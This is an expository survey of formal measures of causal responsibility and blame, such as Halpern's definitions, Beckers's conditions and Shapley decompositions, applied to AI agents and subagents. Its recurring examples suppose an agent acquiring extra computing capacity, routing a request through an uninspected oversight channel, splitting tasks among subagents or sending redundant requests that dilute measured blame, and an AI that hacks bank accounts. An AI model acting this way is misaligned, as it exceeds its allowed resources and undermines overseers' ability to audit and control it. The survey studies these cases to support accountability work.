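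Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables, so that the degree is the weight of the action divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else has to change for the action to be pivotal. In their example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people degree 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since the porch would have held if either had stayed away. Weights make no difference here, because nothing else has to change for either person to be pivotal. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, either load would be enough to collapse it. The unweighted degrees would then be 1/2 each, while weighting by pounds would give 0.9 to the person who dumped 900 pounds and 0.1 to the other.

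Halpern calls the count of changes an "admittedly naive" definition and considers alternatives. The degree could fall exponentially with the number of changes k, as 1/2^k, which would give each voter in an 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. It could also depend on how many different changes would make the action pivotal. In the election with blocks of eight and three, the larger voter could have divided the eight votes in eight other ways, and three of them (3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the smaller voter pivotal, so the smaller voter's degree would be 3/8. With blocks of one and a thousand, only the 500–500 split makes the smaller voter pivotal, so the degree would be 1/1000.

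Experiments on people's judgments give some support to this last variant. Halpern cites evidence from Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) that people assign responsibility by something like the original count. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) argued that people also consider how many ways the action could have become pivotal. Suppose that H releases the units on receiving either S1's request or B's request with a countersignature from C, and that all of them have acted. A's instruction would have been pivotal if either B had not filed or C had not signed. The formula gives A degree 1/2, the same as if B needed no countersignature. If Zultan and colleagues are right, people would hold A more responsible when the countersignature is required, because the alternative route to the release could have failed at two points instead of one.

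### Blame as an expectation

Computing a degree of responsibility requires a known causal model and a known context. An agent about to act may be sure of neither. Chockler and Halpern represent its uncertainty as a set of situations, each consisting of a causal model M and a context u, with a probability for each situation. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the agent should expect its action to have:

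blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u)

Here dr(M, u) is the action's degree of responsibility in that situation after an intervention that makes the agent perform it.

Suppose ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live bullet and the others held blanks, and none of the marksmen knew which was which. The one with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each assigned probability 1/10 to having the live bullet, so each has degree of blame 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. Mistaken beliefs can put the two measures at opposite extremes. A marksman who was wrongly certain of firing a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0, and these values are reversed for one who was wrongly certain of firing the live bullet.

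Blame is also 1/10 each if all ten rifles are live, all the marksmen know it, and the bullets strike together. Any one shot would be pivotal only if the other nine marksmen held their fire, so each marksman is certain to have responsibility 1/10. Blame of 1/10 can therefore mean either a small chance of being the only killer or the certainty of being one of ten.

The degree of blame depends on whose uncertainty we use. In the forest fire example, Halpern takes three equally likely situations. In the first, lightning strikes, nobody drops a match, and one source of fire is enough. In the second, there is both lightning and a match, and either is enough. In the third, there are both, and the fire needs both. The match has degrees of responsibility 0, 1/2 and 1, which Halpern averages to get a blame of 1/2. That is the right expectation for an onlooker who does not know whether anyone dropped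 a match. For an arsonist deciding whether to drop it, the definition requires setting the match variable to 1 in all three situations. The first situation then also has two sufficient sources, so the degrees become 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the blame rises to 2/3.

The doctor whose drug killed a patient with high blood pressure has a blame of 0 if the drug could not kill in any situation he considered possible, because every term in the sum is then 0. His blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs he would have had after reading about the side effect and measuring the patient's blood pressure. If nobody could have known about the side effect, his blame is 0 even when it is calculated from the beliefs he should have had.

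Blame can also be calculated from beliefs held after the event. Chockler and Halpern adapt an example from Glenn Shafer in which Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield and his neighbour Glenn catches a cold. The spray raises the probability of a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and a cold costs $300. Before the event, the expected cost to Glenn of the spraying is $30. Once Glenn has a cold, he belongs either to the 20 percent who would have caught it anyway or to the 10 percent who catch it only because of the spray. The chance that the spray was a cause is therefore one in three, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage due to him is $100.

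Each of three sets of beliefs plays a part in some legal theory of responsibility: those the agent had, those it should have had and those it has afterwards. For an AI agent that drew on a shared pool, an auditor would have to choose one of these sets before calculating the agent's degree of blame.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives that Chockler and Halpern's blame leaves out, together with their cost. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they define

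δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)),

which is how much more likely the agent made the outcome by choosing a over a′. They then multiply δ by

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative.

If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but we wouldn't usually blame Bob for doing nothing. If dying has a cost of 99, doing nothing has a cost of 0, and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is 1 × (100 − 99)/100, or 0.01. A much larger N would bring it close to 1, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

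The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In another example, six people die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If pulling the lever has zero cost, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth.

A newspaper reported in November 2012 that a candidate had tied with his opponent and that his wife had not voted. She woke about ten minutes before the polls closed, and he told her he didn't think one vote would matter. Her not voting was pivotal, so it has degree of responsibility 1 for his failure to win outright. Her blameworthiness is tiny, because a tie was very unlikely beforehand. The cost factor lowers it further, since she worked nights, was training as a nurse and had three children.

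Costs are harder to determine for an AI agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure them with the agent's own utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. An agent that places great value on finishing its task would find it costly to forgo a request for more capacity, and the formula would therefore lower its blameworthiness. An auditor would probably want to set the costs independently of the agent's utility function.

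The same paper defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it could not harm Sibella, but not if it could not harm Rufus, so he intends only Rufus's death. He can still be highly blameworthy for Sibella's death, because the formula for blameworthiness does not include intention.

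The measure can assign almost no blame to each member of a group that is highly blameworthy as a whole. Suppose that fish stocks collapse if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch, and that all of them overfish. A fisherman who justifiably expected the others to overfish could hardly have changed the outcome, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. The same is true of every other fisherman, but the group could have prevented the collapse, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help to distribute the group's blame, but they leave the method for further research. In a similar situation, copies of an AI agent that accurately predicted one another's behaviour would each have a blameworthiness close to 0 for the same reason.

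### Beckers's conditions for AI systems

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that keeps the fisherman from escaping so easily. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: the agent had control over its action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome, according to the CNESS definition.
- Belief: the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

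For a current AI system, Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of its program as under the system's control. This avoids the debate about free will, but almost any working program then meets the control condition, so responsibility depends mostly on the other two conditions.

The belief condition is circular because it mentions responsibility. Beckers compares two ways of removing the circularity. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees require that the agent failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach instead implies a requirement that the agent failed to minimise the probability of the outcome itself.

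An agent can make an outcome more likely while making it less likely that he causes it. In one example, a bomb has three detonators. One works if only switch 1 is on, another if only switch 2 is on, and the last whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and believes there is a 0.6 probability that someone else will turn on switch 1. Turning on switch 2 makes the explosion certain, so it raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But his action causes the explosion only if switch 1 stays off, which has a probability of 0.4. If he leaves switch 2 off, his omission is a cause whenever switch 1 is on, because the first detonator needs switch 2 to be off. He therefore has a 0.6 probability of causing the explosion by doing nothing. Braham and van Hees's condition would clear him if he turned on switch 2, even though doing so made the explosion certain.

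Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition fails for a highly trained firing squad in which every rifle is live. Each marksman knows that the prisoner will die whatever he does, so none of them raises the probability of death, and under the condition nobody is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable and combines the two conditions. An agent meets his belief condition if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

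He extends this to a degree of responsibility, which differs from Chockler and Halpern's. The degree is 0 for an agent that is not responsible. For a responsible agent, we compare its action with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely. If several alternatives tie, we use one that is least likely to cause the outcome. The degree is the amount by which the agent's action raised the probability of the outcome compared with that alternative, plus α times the amount by which it raised the probability of causing the outcome. The second amount counts as 0 if it is negative, and α is a weight the user chooses.

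The grant variant with applicant B shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose that A knows how the assistant and the officer work, assigns probability q to B also filing a request, and would lose nothing by refraining. If B does file, A's blame is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 1/2, or 1 − q/2. A's blameworthiness is 1 − q, and Beckers's degree is 1 − q + α.

| A's belief beforehand | Chockler and Halpern's blame | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
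|---|---|---|---|
| B will not file | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |
| B is as likely as not to file | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 + α |
| B will certainly file | 1/2 | 0 | α |

Blameworthiness is the only measure that falls to zero when A is sure that somebody else would have taken the units. Blame or Beckers's degree is therefore better for discouraging agents from joining in whenever they expect others to act. However, Beckers's degree can exceed 1, and its value in the last row depends entirely on α, for which he gives no number.

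Beckers tests his measure against an experiment by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado (2021) on how people judge agents who act typically or atypically. People held the agent who acted typically more responsible when either of two actions was enough for the outcome, but held the agent who acted atypically more responsible when both actions were needed. The agents' beliefs about each other can explain the reversal. If either action is enough, an agent with an unreliable partner expects its own action to matter a great deal, whereas the unreliable agent can expect its partner to act anyway. If both are needed, the unreliable agent can count on its partner, so it expects the outcome to depend on its own action. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can't produce this pattern, since it gives both agents 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Their degree of blame ranks the agents in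 the same order as Beckers's measure, which suggests that people's judgments of responsibility are partly judgments of what the formal theories call blame.

### What an AI system believes

Blame, blameworthiness and Beckers's degree all require a probability for each situation the agent considered possible. A planning program that computes with an explicit causal model may store such probabilities, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. An auditor could estimate the probabilities from what the model wrote while working on the task, what it answers when asked, or what its choices imply about its expectations, but these sources may conflict. Beckers treats the probabilities as given, so his definition provides no way to find them for an AI system.

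An auditor can avoid this problem by using the beliefs the system should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow any probabilities the user considers appropriate. They would not accept a drunk driver's own low estimate of the risk of an accident. The argument is at least as strong for AI agents, because if blame depended on an agent's actual beliefs, an operator could reduce the agent's blame by keeping it uninformed.

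*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies such a standard to systems in which an AI model decides cases it is confident about and refers uncertain ones to a person. The standard is that the AI should always consider whether asking for human help would reduce the chance of a bad outcome. An error is avoidable if it would not have happened had the person decided every case, and inevitable otherwise. The person is responsible only for inevitable errors in cases the AI referred. The AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible for every other error, including those the person would also have made in cases the AI did not refer.

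They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, which the system had to classify as showing pneumonia or not. They used a small neural network as the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, as the "doctor". The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.896 when the "doctor" classified every X-ray and 0.831 for the combined system. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors. Of the inevitable errors, 2 were in cases the AI had referred to the "doctor" and 83 were in cases it had classified itself.

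By these rules, the AI and the designers are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. In 83 of those 156, referring the case would not have changed the result. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive but defend it by appealing to the standard, since the AI could not have known that the doctor would also be wrong. That is a reasonable ground for criticising the AI's conduct, but it makes responsibility depend on whether the AI followed a rule about asking for help, even when following the rule would not have prevented the error.

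The test also provides little evidence about real doctors, because no person took part. Qi and colleagues define overall blameworthiness as a difference between two probabilities, but for the X-rays they use the drop in F1 score. In a second study, where GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders, they subtract a measure of agreement with the reference marks (0.478) from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. Neither figure is a difference between probabilities, so the two can't be compared with each other or with the values in the grant case.

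Their framework covers single decisions and leaves sequences of decisions for future work. An AI agent that instructs an assistant, waits for the reply and then tries another approach makes a sequence of decisions, and what it ought to believe changes with each reply.

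## Does responsibility pass through subagents, people and institutions?

In the basic grant case, A's instruction, S1's request and H's approval are each but-for causes of the release, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If A's instruction reached S1 through ten further assistants, and each simply passed it on, A would still have degree 1. An agent can't lower its degree by putting more subagents between itself and the pool.

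All ten of those assistants would also have degree 1, so the measure does not distinguish the agent that started the process from the ones that relayed it. If the modeller adds a variable for the operator who set the task, A becomes a relay too. To identify an originator, an auditor needs information that the degree leaves out, such as which agent foresaw the release or which one chose this way of doing the task over others.

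Adding the degrees together causes a further problem, because the total depends on how the agents are counted. If A and S1 count as one agent, that agent has degree 1. If they count as two, A still has degree 1 but so does S1, and their total is 2, although nothing about the pool has changed.

### When causation fails to carry along a chain

Actual causation is not transitive. If A causes B and B causes C, A need not be a cause of C, as in the example of the patient treated on Monday. The usual counterexample comes from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A dog bites a man's right hand, so he uses his left hand to press the button that sets off a bomb. Without the bite, he would have pressed it with his right hand. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion, but few people would say the bite caused the explosion.

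The bite is not a cause of the explosion under the HP definition either. Let the button variable have three values: not pressed, pressed with the right hand, and pressed with the left. Removing the bite changes the value from left to right, and the bomb still explodes. It also explodes if we remove the bite but hold the variable at "left". The explosion depends on whether the button is pressed, which the bite did not affect.

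Halpern has given two conditions that together guarantee that but-for causation carries from a first event through a middle one to a last:

- By changing the first variable, we can bring the middle variable to any of its possible values.
- Every causal path from the first variable to the last runs through the middle one.

This follows because the middle event is a but-for cause of the last, so some other value of the middle variable would have prevented the last event. The first condition ensures that we can produce that value by changing the first variable. The second ensures that the change cannot restore the outcome by another route. The dog bite violates the first condition, because no change to the bite leaves the button unpressed. The Monday treatment violates the second, because it affects the patient's health directly as well as through Tuesday's dose.

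Both conditions hold at each step of the basic grant case, so A's instruction is a cause of the release. They can fail in a similar case. Suppose H was going to release 30 units, A persuades him to release 40, and a job that needs 20 units then runs. A caused H to release 40 units rather than 30, and the job would not have run if H had released nothing. But without A, H would still have released 30 units, which is enough for the job to run. A is therefore a cause of the extra 10 units leaving the pool, but not of the job running.

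### Intermediaries who choose

So far H has approved every valid request, as a machine would, but a real officer can refuse. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal theorists whose work led to the NESS test, held that the causal connection between a wrongdoer and a harm is broken if another person later makes a free and informed choice to bring about that harm. In their view, someone who persuades another person gives him a reason to act but does not, strictly speaking, cause his action. If they are right, an AI agent that persuades a fully informed officer to hand over computing capacity has not caused the release, but an agent that gets the same capacity by tricking software has caused it.

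Causal models contain no such rule. We can represent H's discretion with a background variable V, which is 1 if he is willing to approve, so that he approves when both S1 and V are 1. He did approve, so V was 1, and the release still depends on A's instruction, which keeps A's degree of responsibility at 1. H's freedom makes a difference only beforehand, when A is uncertain whether he will approve. If A thought H had a 0.8 probability of approving, A's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as if the request had to pass through a machine that worked four times out of five.

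Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends a similar symmetry in moral philosophy. He compares two cases in which a man called Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him, and it does. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases.

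His argument starts from the premise that people directly control only their decisions and the movements of their bodies. Whether a bullet hits its target depends partly on the world, since a bird might fly into its path. To hold people responsible for anything beyond their own movements, we need a principle that extends responsibility to consequences. Blomberg's principle is that a person who is responsible for an action is also responsible for an outcome if the action caused it, and the person intended and foresaw that it would do so in roughly that way. A parallel principle covers blame. Stringer meets the requirements whether he moves his finger or his lips.

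Omar's guilt does not reduce Stringer's. Blomberg calls someone "fully" blameworthy if they are blameworthy without excuse and in proportion to the harm they intended and foresaw, and two people can both be fully blameworthy for one death. Neither this kind of blame nor the degree of responsibility is a fixed quantity that the people involved divide among themselves.

Some philosophers object that nobody can cause a free action. Blomberg replies that ordinary life would then make little sense, because people constantly cause one another to do things, for example by asking for directions. A more interesting objection is that the causal link is fragile, since Omar has many other wishes and the sight of a police car outside Mouzone's house might have stopped him. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that an agent is responsible for a result only if its behaviour was the most robust earlier cause,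 meaning roughly the one that would still have produced the result in the widest range of slightly different circumstances. The most robust cause of a free action is usually the intention of the person who performs it.

Blomberg answers that intermediaries can be reliable. Omar might be so vengeful that little could have stopped him, and agreements and chains of command also make people's behaviour predictable. An office that approves every valid request may be a more dependable instrument than a gun. Blomberg also argues that responsibility doesn't require robustness. In a case from Alfred Mele, a supremely intelligent being called Diana works out that if she assembles a zygote in a precise way, it will grow into a person who performs a certain act thirty years later. If that act is a killing and she intended it, she seems responsible for it, even though the slightest change in circumstances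 would have defeated her plan.

Blomberg's principle requires that the first action *caused* the outcome, so it can't be used to persuade anyone who agrees with Hart and Honoré that an intervening free act keeps the first action from being a cause. But both sides can accept that Mouzone would have lived if Stringer had kept quiet. They disagree partly about whether to call that dependence causation, and for measuring influence the dependence matters more than what we call it. A measure that stopped tracing influence at every free choice would assign none to an agent that worked entirely by persuasion.

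The moral half of the argument is harder to apply to AI agents. One of Blomberg's conditions for responsibility is the ability to feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation, and it is doubtful that any current AI agent has this ability. He offers his conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so an agent that fails one could still be responsible. The argument applies more directly to a person who deploys an agent to talk somebody into something. The argument also focuses on intended outcomes. On Blomberg's account, someone who merely fails to take care to prevent his agent from manipulating people would be less than fully blameworthy for what those people then do.

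### Choices that respond to earlier choices

A later agent may also choose its action to defeat an earlier one. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that the HP definition gives a strange result in such cases. The framework in their title describes several agents that act over a series of steps, each with only partial knowledge of the situation. They turn it into a causal model by writing an equation for every state, observation and action, and they use background variables to represent the random draws.

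In their example, a bodyguard suspects that someone will try to poison the man he protects. He can put an antidote in the man's water or his wine, and he chooses the water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. The antidote works only in the same glass as the poison, so the man dies. If the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water.

The assassin's action is a but-for cause of the death, because the antidote would have neutralized poison in the water. The bodyguard's action is not, because if the antidote had gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. But the modified HP definition lets us hold the assassin's action at its actual value, poison in the wine, while we move the antidote to the wine. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard's choice of the water counts as a cause of the death. It also counts as a cause under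 the original and updated definitions. In effect, all three compare what happened with a scenario in which the assassin poisons the wine even after seeing the antidote go into it, although he would actually have switched glasses.

Adding a theory of normality does not help. Since the assassin always avoids the antidote, we might rank any world in which poison and antidote end up in the same glass as less normal than the actual world. That rules out the witness that makes the bodyguard a cause, but also the one that makes the assassin a cause, which leaves the death with no cause.

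Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of actual cause that uses each agent's *information state*, which summarises everything the agent bases its decision on. The definition starts with a minimal set of actions such that changing all of them would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the actual situation and the changed one. Otherwise, the action belongs to the contingency, which helps to show that the cause mattered but is not part of it.

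This definition clears the bodyguard because it requires the set of actions to be minimal. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so no minimal set contains both actions, and changing the bodyguard's action alone would not have saved the victim. The comparison of information states matters in other cases, such as when an assassin would have poisoned the water later if he had not already done so.

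Oversight of AI agents can have the same structure. Suppose requests to a pool of units can go through either of two channels, and the office in charge has the staff to inspect only one. An agent sees which channel the office has chosen and files an improper request through the other. The HP definition counts the office's choice of channel as a cause of the loss, while the new definition counts only the agent's request. The new definition's answer seems better, because the office would have lost the units whichever channel it inspected.

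The answer depends on how the agent would have behaved if the office had chosen differently. If the agent would have used the same channel regardless, the office's choice was a but-for cause after all. Rerunning the agent with the inspection moved might settle the question. A drawback of the new definition is that its contingencies can include only actions, not other events such as whether a rock hit a bottle. If Suzy and Billy throw at the same moment, neither reacting to the other, the smallest change that saves the bottle is to stop both throws, so Billy's throw becomes part of the cause.

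### How much of an effect runs through other agents

These definitions determine whether an action was a cause. When an early action changes the behaviour of everyone who acts after it, an auditor may also want to know how much of its effect came through their decisions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician who can overrule it. The system recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. Analysis shows that the patient would probably have done well if the system had recommended treatment E. This could be because E was the better treatment, or because E was just as bad and the clinician would have overruled it and given something else.

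The change in the expected outcome if the system had recommended E, given everything that actually happened, is the *total counterfactual effect* of that alternative. To find the part that runs through the clinician, the method compares three scenarios:

1. The system recommends E, and everyone responds to that as they naturally would.
2. The system recommends C, and everything happens as it did.
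3. The system recommends C and takes all its actual later actions, but the clinician does what he would have done in scenario 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in scenario 3 minus the outcome in scenario 2. The same method works for any group of agents. The group's members behave as they did in scenario 1, while everyone else repeats what they actually did.

An older method, which follows effects along chosen paths through the causal graph, uses only two scenarios and can go wrong when treatment lasts several rounds. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. A different recommendation in the first round could change the patient's condition in the second, and so what the clinician does. The simplest path-based version blocks this influence and always gives zero for the effect through the clinician. A modified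 version lets the influence through, but it can give a nonzero effect even when the clinician never overrules the system.

The scenarios have to share the same random draws, so records of what happened are not enough by themselves to calculate the effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it can be calculated if each variable's values have a known order and a larger random draw never moves the variable down that order. Eight possible treatments have no obvious order, and the messages that a language model might send are even harder to order.

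They tested the measure in a simulation of sepsis treatment. In treatments that had failed, they looked for single actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and found 9,197. A trust setting controlled how readily the simulated clinician accepted the AI system's recommendations. Even at a fairly high setting of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the AI system's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. So an alternative recommendation often looked valuable largely because of how the clinician would have reacted to it.

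### Dividing an effect between agents and environment

Agent-specific effects don't generally add up to the total, since part of an action's effect goes straight to the environment and the effects through different agents can overlap. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the total in two steps. Let Y₀ be the actual outcome. Let Y₁ be the expected outcome if all later agents respond to the alternative action but the environment still behaves as it would under the original one. Let Y₂ be the expected outcome if the alternative action reaches the environment too. Then

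total effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁),

where the first bracket is the effect through later agents and the second is the effect through the environment. The two parts always add up because Y₁ cancels. The method then divides the agents' part among them with the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds across all the groups it could join.

In one simulated case, a clinician accepted an AI system's advice at step 10 to put a patient on mechanical ventilation, and the treatment failed. Giving vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead would have had a 0.82 probability of success. Of that probability, 0.374 (45.6 percent) came through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI system, and 0.446 (54.4 percent) came through the patient's condition.

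Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to adjust blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond to it. If we leave out the part that ran through the AI system's later recommendations, the clinician bears 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision at step 10 instead of all of it. This reasonably allows for what an agent could foresee, but the percentages depend partly on convention. We could just as well let the environment change first and the agents respond afterwards. The two parts would still add up to 0.82, but the size of each would generally change.

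The grant case reveals a more serious limitation of the method. If A gave no instruction, the release would fall from 40 units to 0. This whole effect runs through later agents, because A never touches the pool. To find the part that runs through H, we let him act as he would have without the instruction, while S1 still files its request. H refuses, and the release falls to 0. To find the part that runs through S1, we remove its request but keep H's actual approval. The release stays at 40. The Shapley value therefore assigns all 40 units to H and none to S1, although H would not have approved anything without S1's request.

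The same thing happened in one of the group's experiments. A language model acted as planner and told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. The researchers made one of these agents pick up a green object instead of the pink one the planner had asked for, and the planner responded by giving it a new destination. The method attributed the agents' part of the effect entirely to the agent that carried the object and none of it to the planner, because the planner can't act on the environment directly. This kind of decomposition shows which agent an effect passed through last. To find out what an orchestrator contributed, an auditor has to use the method to measure the effect of the orchestrator's own instruction.

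In a larger experiment, 600 failed sepsis treatments yielded 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the joint effect through both agents by up to 95 percent, whereas the Shapley values always added up to the joint effect. As the simulated clinician's trust in the AI rose, the share attributed to the clinician shrank, reaching zero when he accepted every recommendation. By this measure, a human supervisor who approves everything contributes nothing to how an effect spreads. This is a useful warning about nominal oversight, but it doesn't follow that such a supervisor bears no responsibility, since refusing might have prevented the outcome.

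### Delegation weights

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, assigns responsibility according to how much authority each agent hands on. A principal delegates a task to a first subagent, which may delegate to a second, and so on. Each step has a degree of delegation α between 0 and 1. At 0 the subagent can only make a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. The accountability weight of the j-th subagent in a chain of k is

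w_j = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_j × (1 − α_{j+1}),

and the weight of the last is the product of all the degrees. Each subagent thus keeps the part of the authority it received that it did not pass on.

Sun states that the weights add up to 1, but by this formula they add up to α₁, the degree of the first delegation. Suppose the principal delegates to a subagent with degree 0.8, and that subagent delegates to a second with degree 0.5. Their weights are 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which add up to 0.8. The error in the proof is in the sum of the weights of all the subagents except the last. That sum is α₁ minus the product of all the degrees, but the proof replaces α₁ with 1. The missing 0.2 is the authority the principal kept. The definition gives the principal no weight, so the simplest correction is to give it 1 − α₁.

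Even with this correction, an agent that delegates fully keeps no responsibility. If A lets S1 act without review, A has weight 0 and S1 has weight 1. An agent could therefore avoid responsibility by handing the whole task to a temporary subagent, which a measure for AI agents should prevent. The weights may still help show who could have reviewed a decision, but they describe the transfer of authority, not its consequences. Sun's paper describes experiments on medical, financial and educational data but doesn't yet report results.

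The weights also don't cover people and institutions that an agent influences without delegating to them. H's authority over the pool comes from its owner, not from A, so he is not part of A's chain of delegation. The table compares the three approaches in the basic grant case.

| Measure | A, which instructs | S1, which files | H, who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
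| Division of the effect of A's instruction | source of all 40 units | 0 units | 40 units |
| Delegation weight, if A delegates fully | 0 | 1 | outside the chain |

### How people judge instructors and executors

People's judgments don't exactly follow any of these rules. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in the United Kingdom and the United States short stories in which a person and an AI system together caused bank accounts to be hacked. Participants rated both the person and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the losses, how much each was to blame and how well each could foresee the result. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each of them.

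In the first study, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system decided on its own to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the system an average causality rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. Later studies varied the instruction and, in some stories, swapped the roles, with an AI system instructing a person who then did the hacking. Roughly 50 to 80 people judged each version.

| Instructor and executor | Instruction | Instructor's causality rating (approx.) | Executor's causality rating (approx.) |
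|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructs AI system | hack bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| Person instructs AI system | make money | 51 | 80 |
| AI system instructs person | hack bank accounts | 56 | 84 |
| AI system instructs person | make money | 27 | 93 |

When the instruction left the method open, participants considered whoever chose to hack the accounts the greater cause, whether that was the person or the AI system. This fits Hart and Honoré's idea that a later free choice replaces earlier events as the cause. When the instruction was to hack the accounts, participants rated the person the greater cause, whether the person gave the instruction or carried it out. An AI system that gave this instruction was rated about 26 points lower than a person who gave it, but its rating of 56 was still well above zero, so participants did not think the human executor's free choice ended the AI system's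 causal role.

The ratings also separate how much an outcome depends on a party from how strongly that party is seen as its cause, which the degree of responsibility combines. When a person told an AI system to hack the accounts, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely if either had been absent (ratings of 24 and 22). Both therefore pass the but-for test, but participants rated the person 20 points higher as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI system as having little autonomy. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which both parties were human, participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as the cause.

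These are opinions about variations on a single fictional crime, and people might judge a request for computing capacity quite differently. They are also a poor basis for a measure that should stay the same when an agent is split into parts. In the last study, the story described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's causality rating fell from about 51 to 25, although the user still asked only for money.

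## What happens when several causes would each have been enough?

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes operate and some of them would have been enough to produce it without the rest. In the grant variant with applicant B, either request would have been enough for the officer to release the 40 units, so neither A's instruction nor B's request is a but-for cause. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the release depends on it only once the other request is removed. H still has degree 1, since nothing leaves the pool without his approval.

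Each applicant's degree of responsibility falls as more applicants file. If n unconnected applicants all file valid requests, n − 1 of them have to drop out before the remaining one becomes pivotal, so each has degree 1/n. But the release becomes more likely as n grows. The table assumes that each request independently reaches H with probability 0.8, so at least one arrives with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ. The last column covers a different case, where A sends one instruction to n assistants, who each file a request.

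| Number of requests | Probability that at least one arrives | Degree of each request if all arrive | Degree of a single instruction behind all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9999999 | 1/10 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern point out that this decline is useful in engineering. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. If a program has to reach a certain condition at some point and does so in three of its states, each state has degree 1/3, and the program still meets the requirement if any two of them fail. Low degrees throughout a system are therefore a sign of fault tolerance. But the decline also makes an auditor's job harder. An agent trying hard to get computing capacity has good reason to send redundant requests, which make its success more certain but lower the degree of each request.

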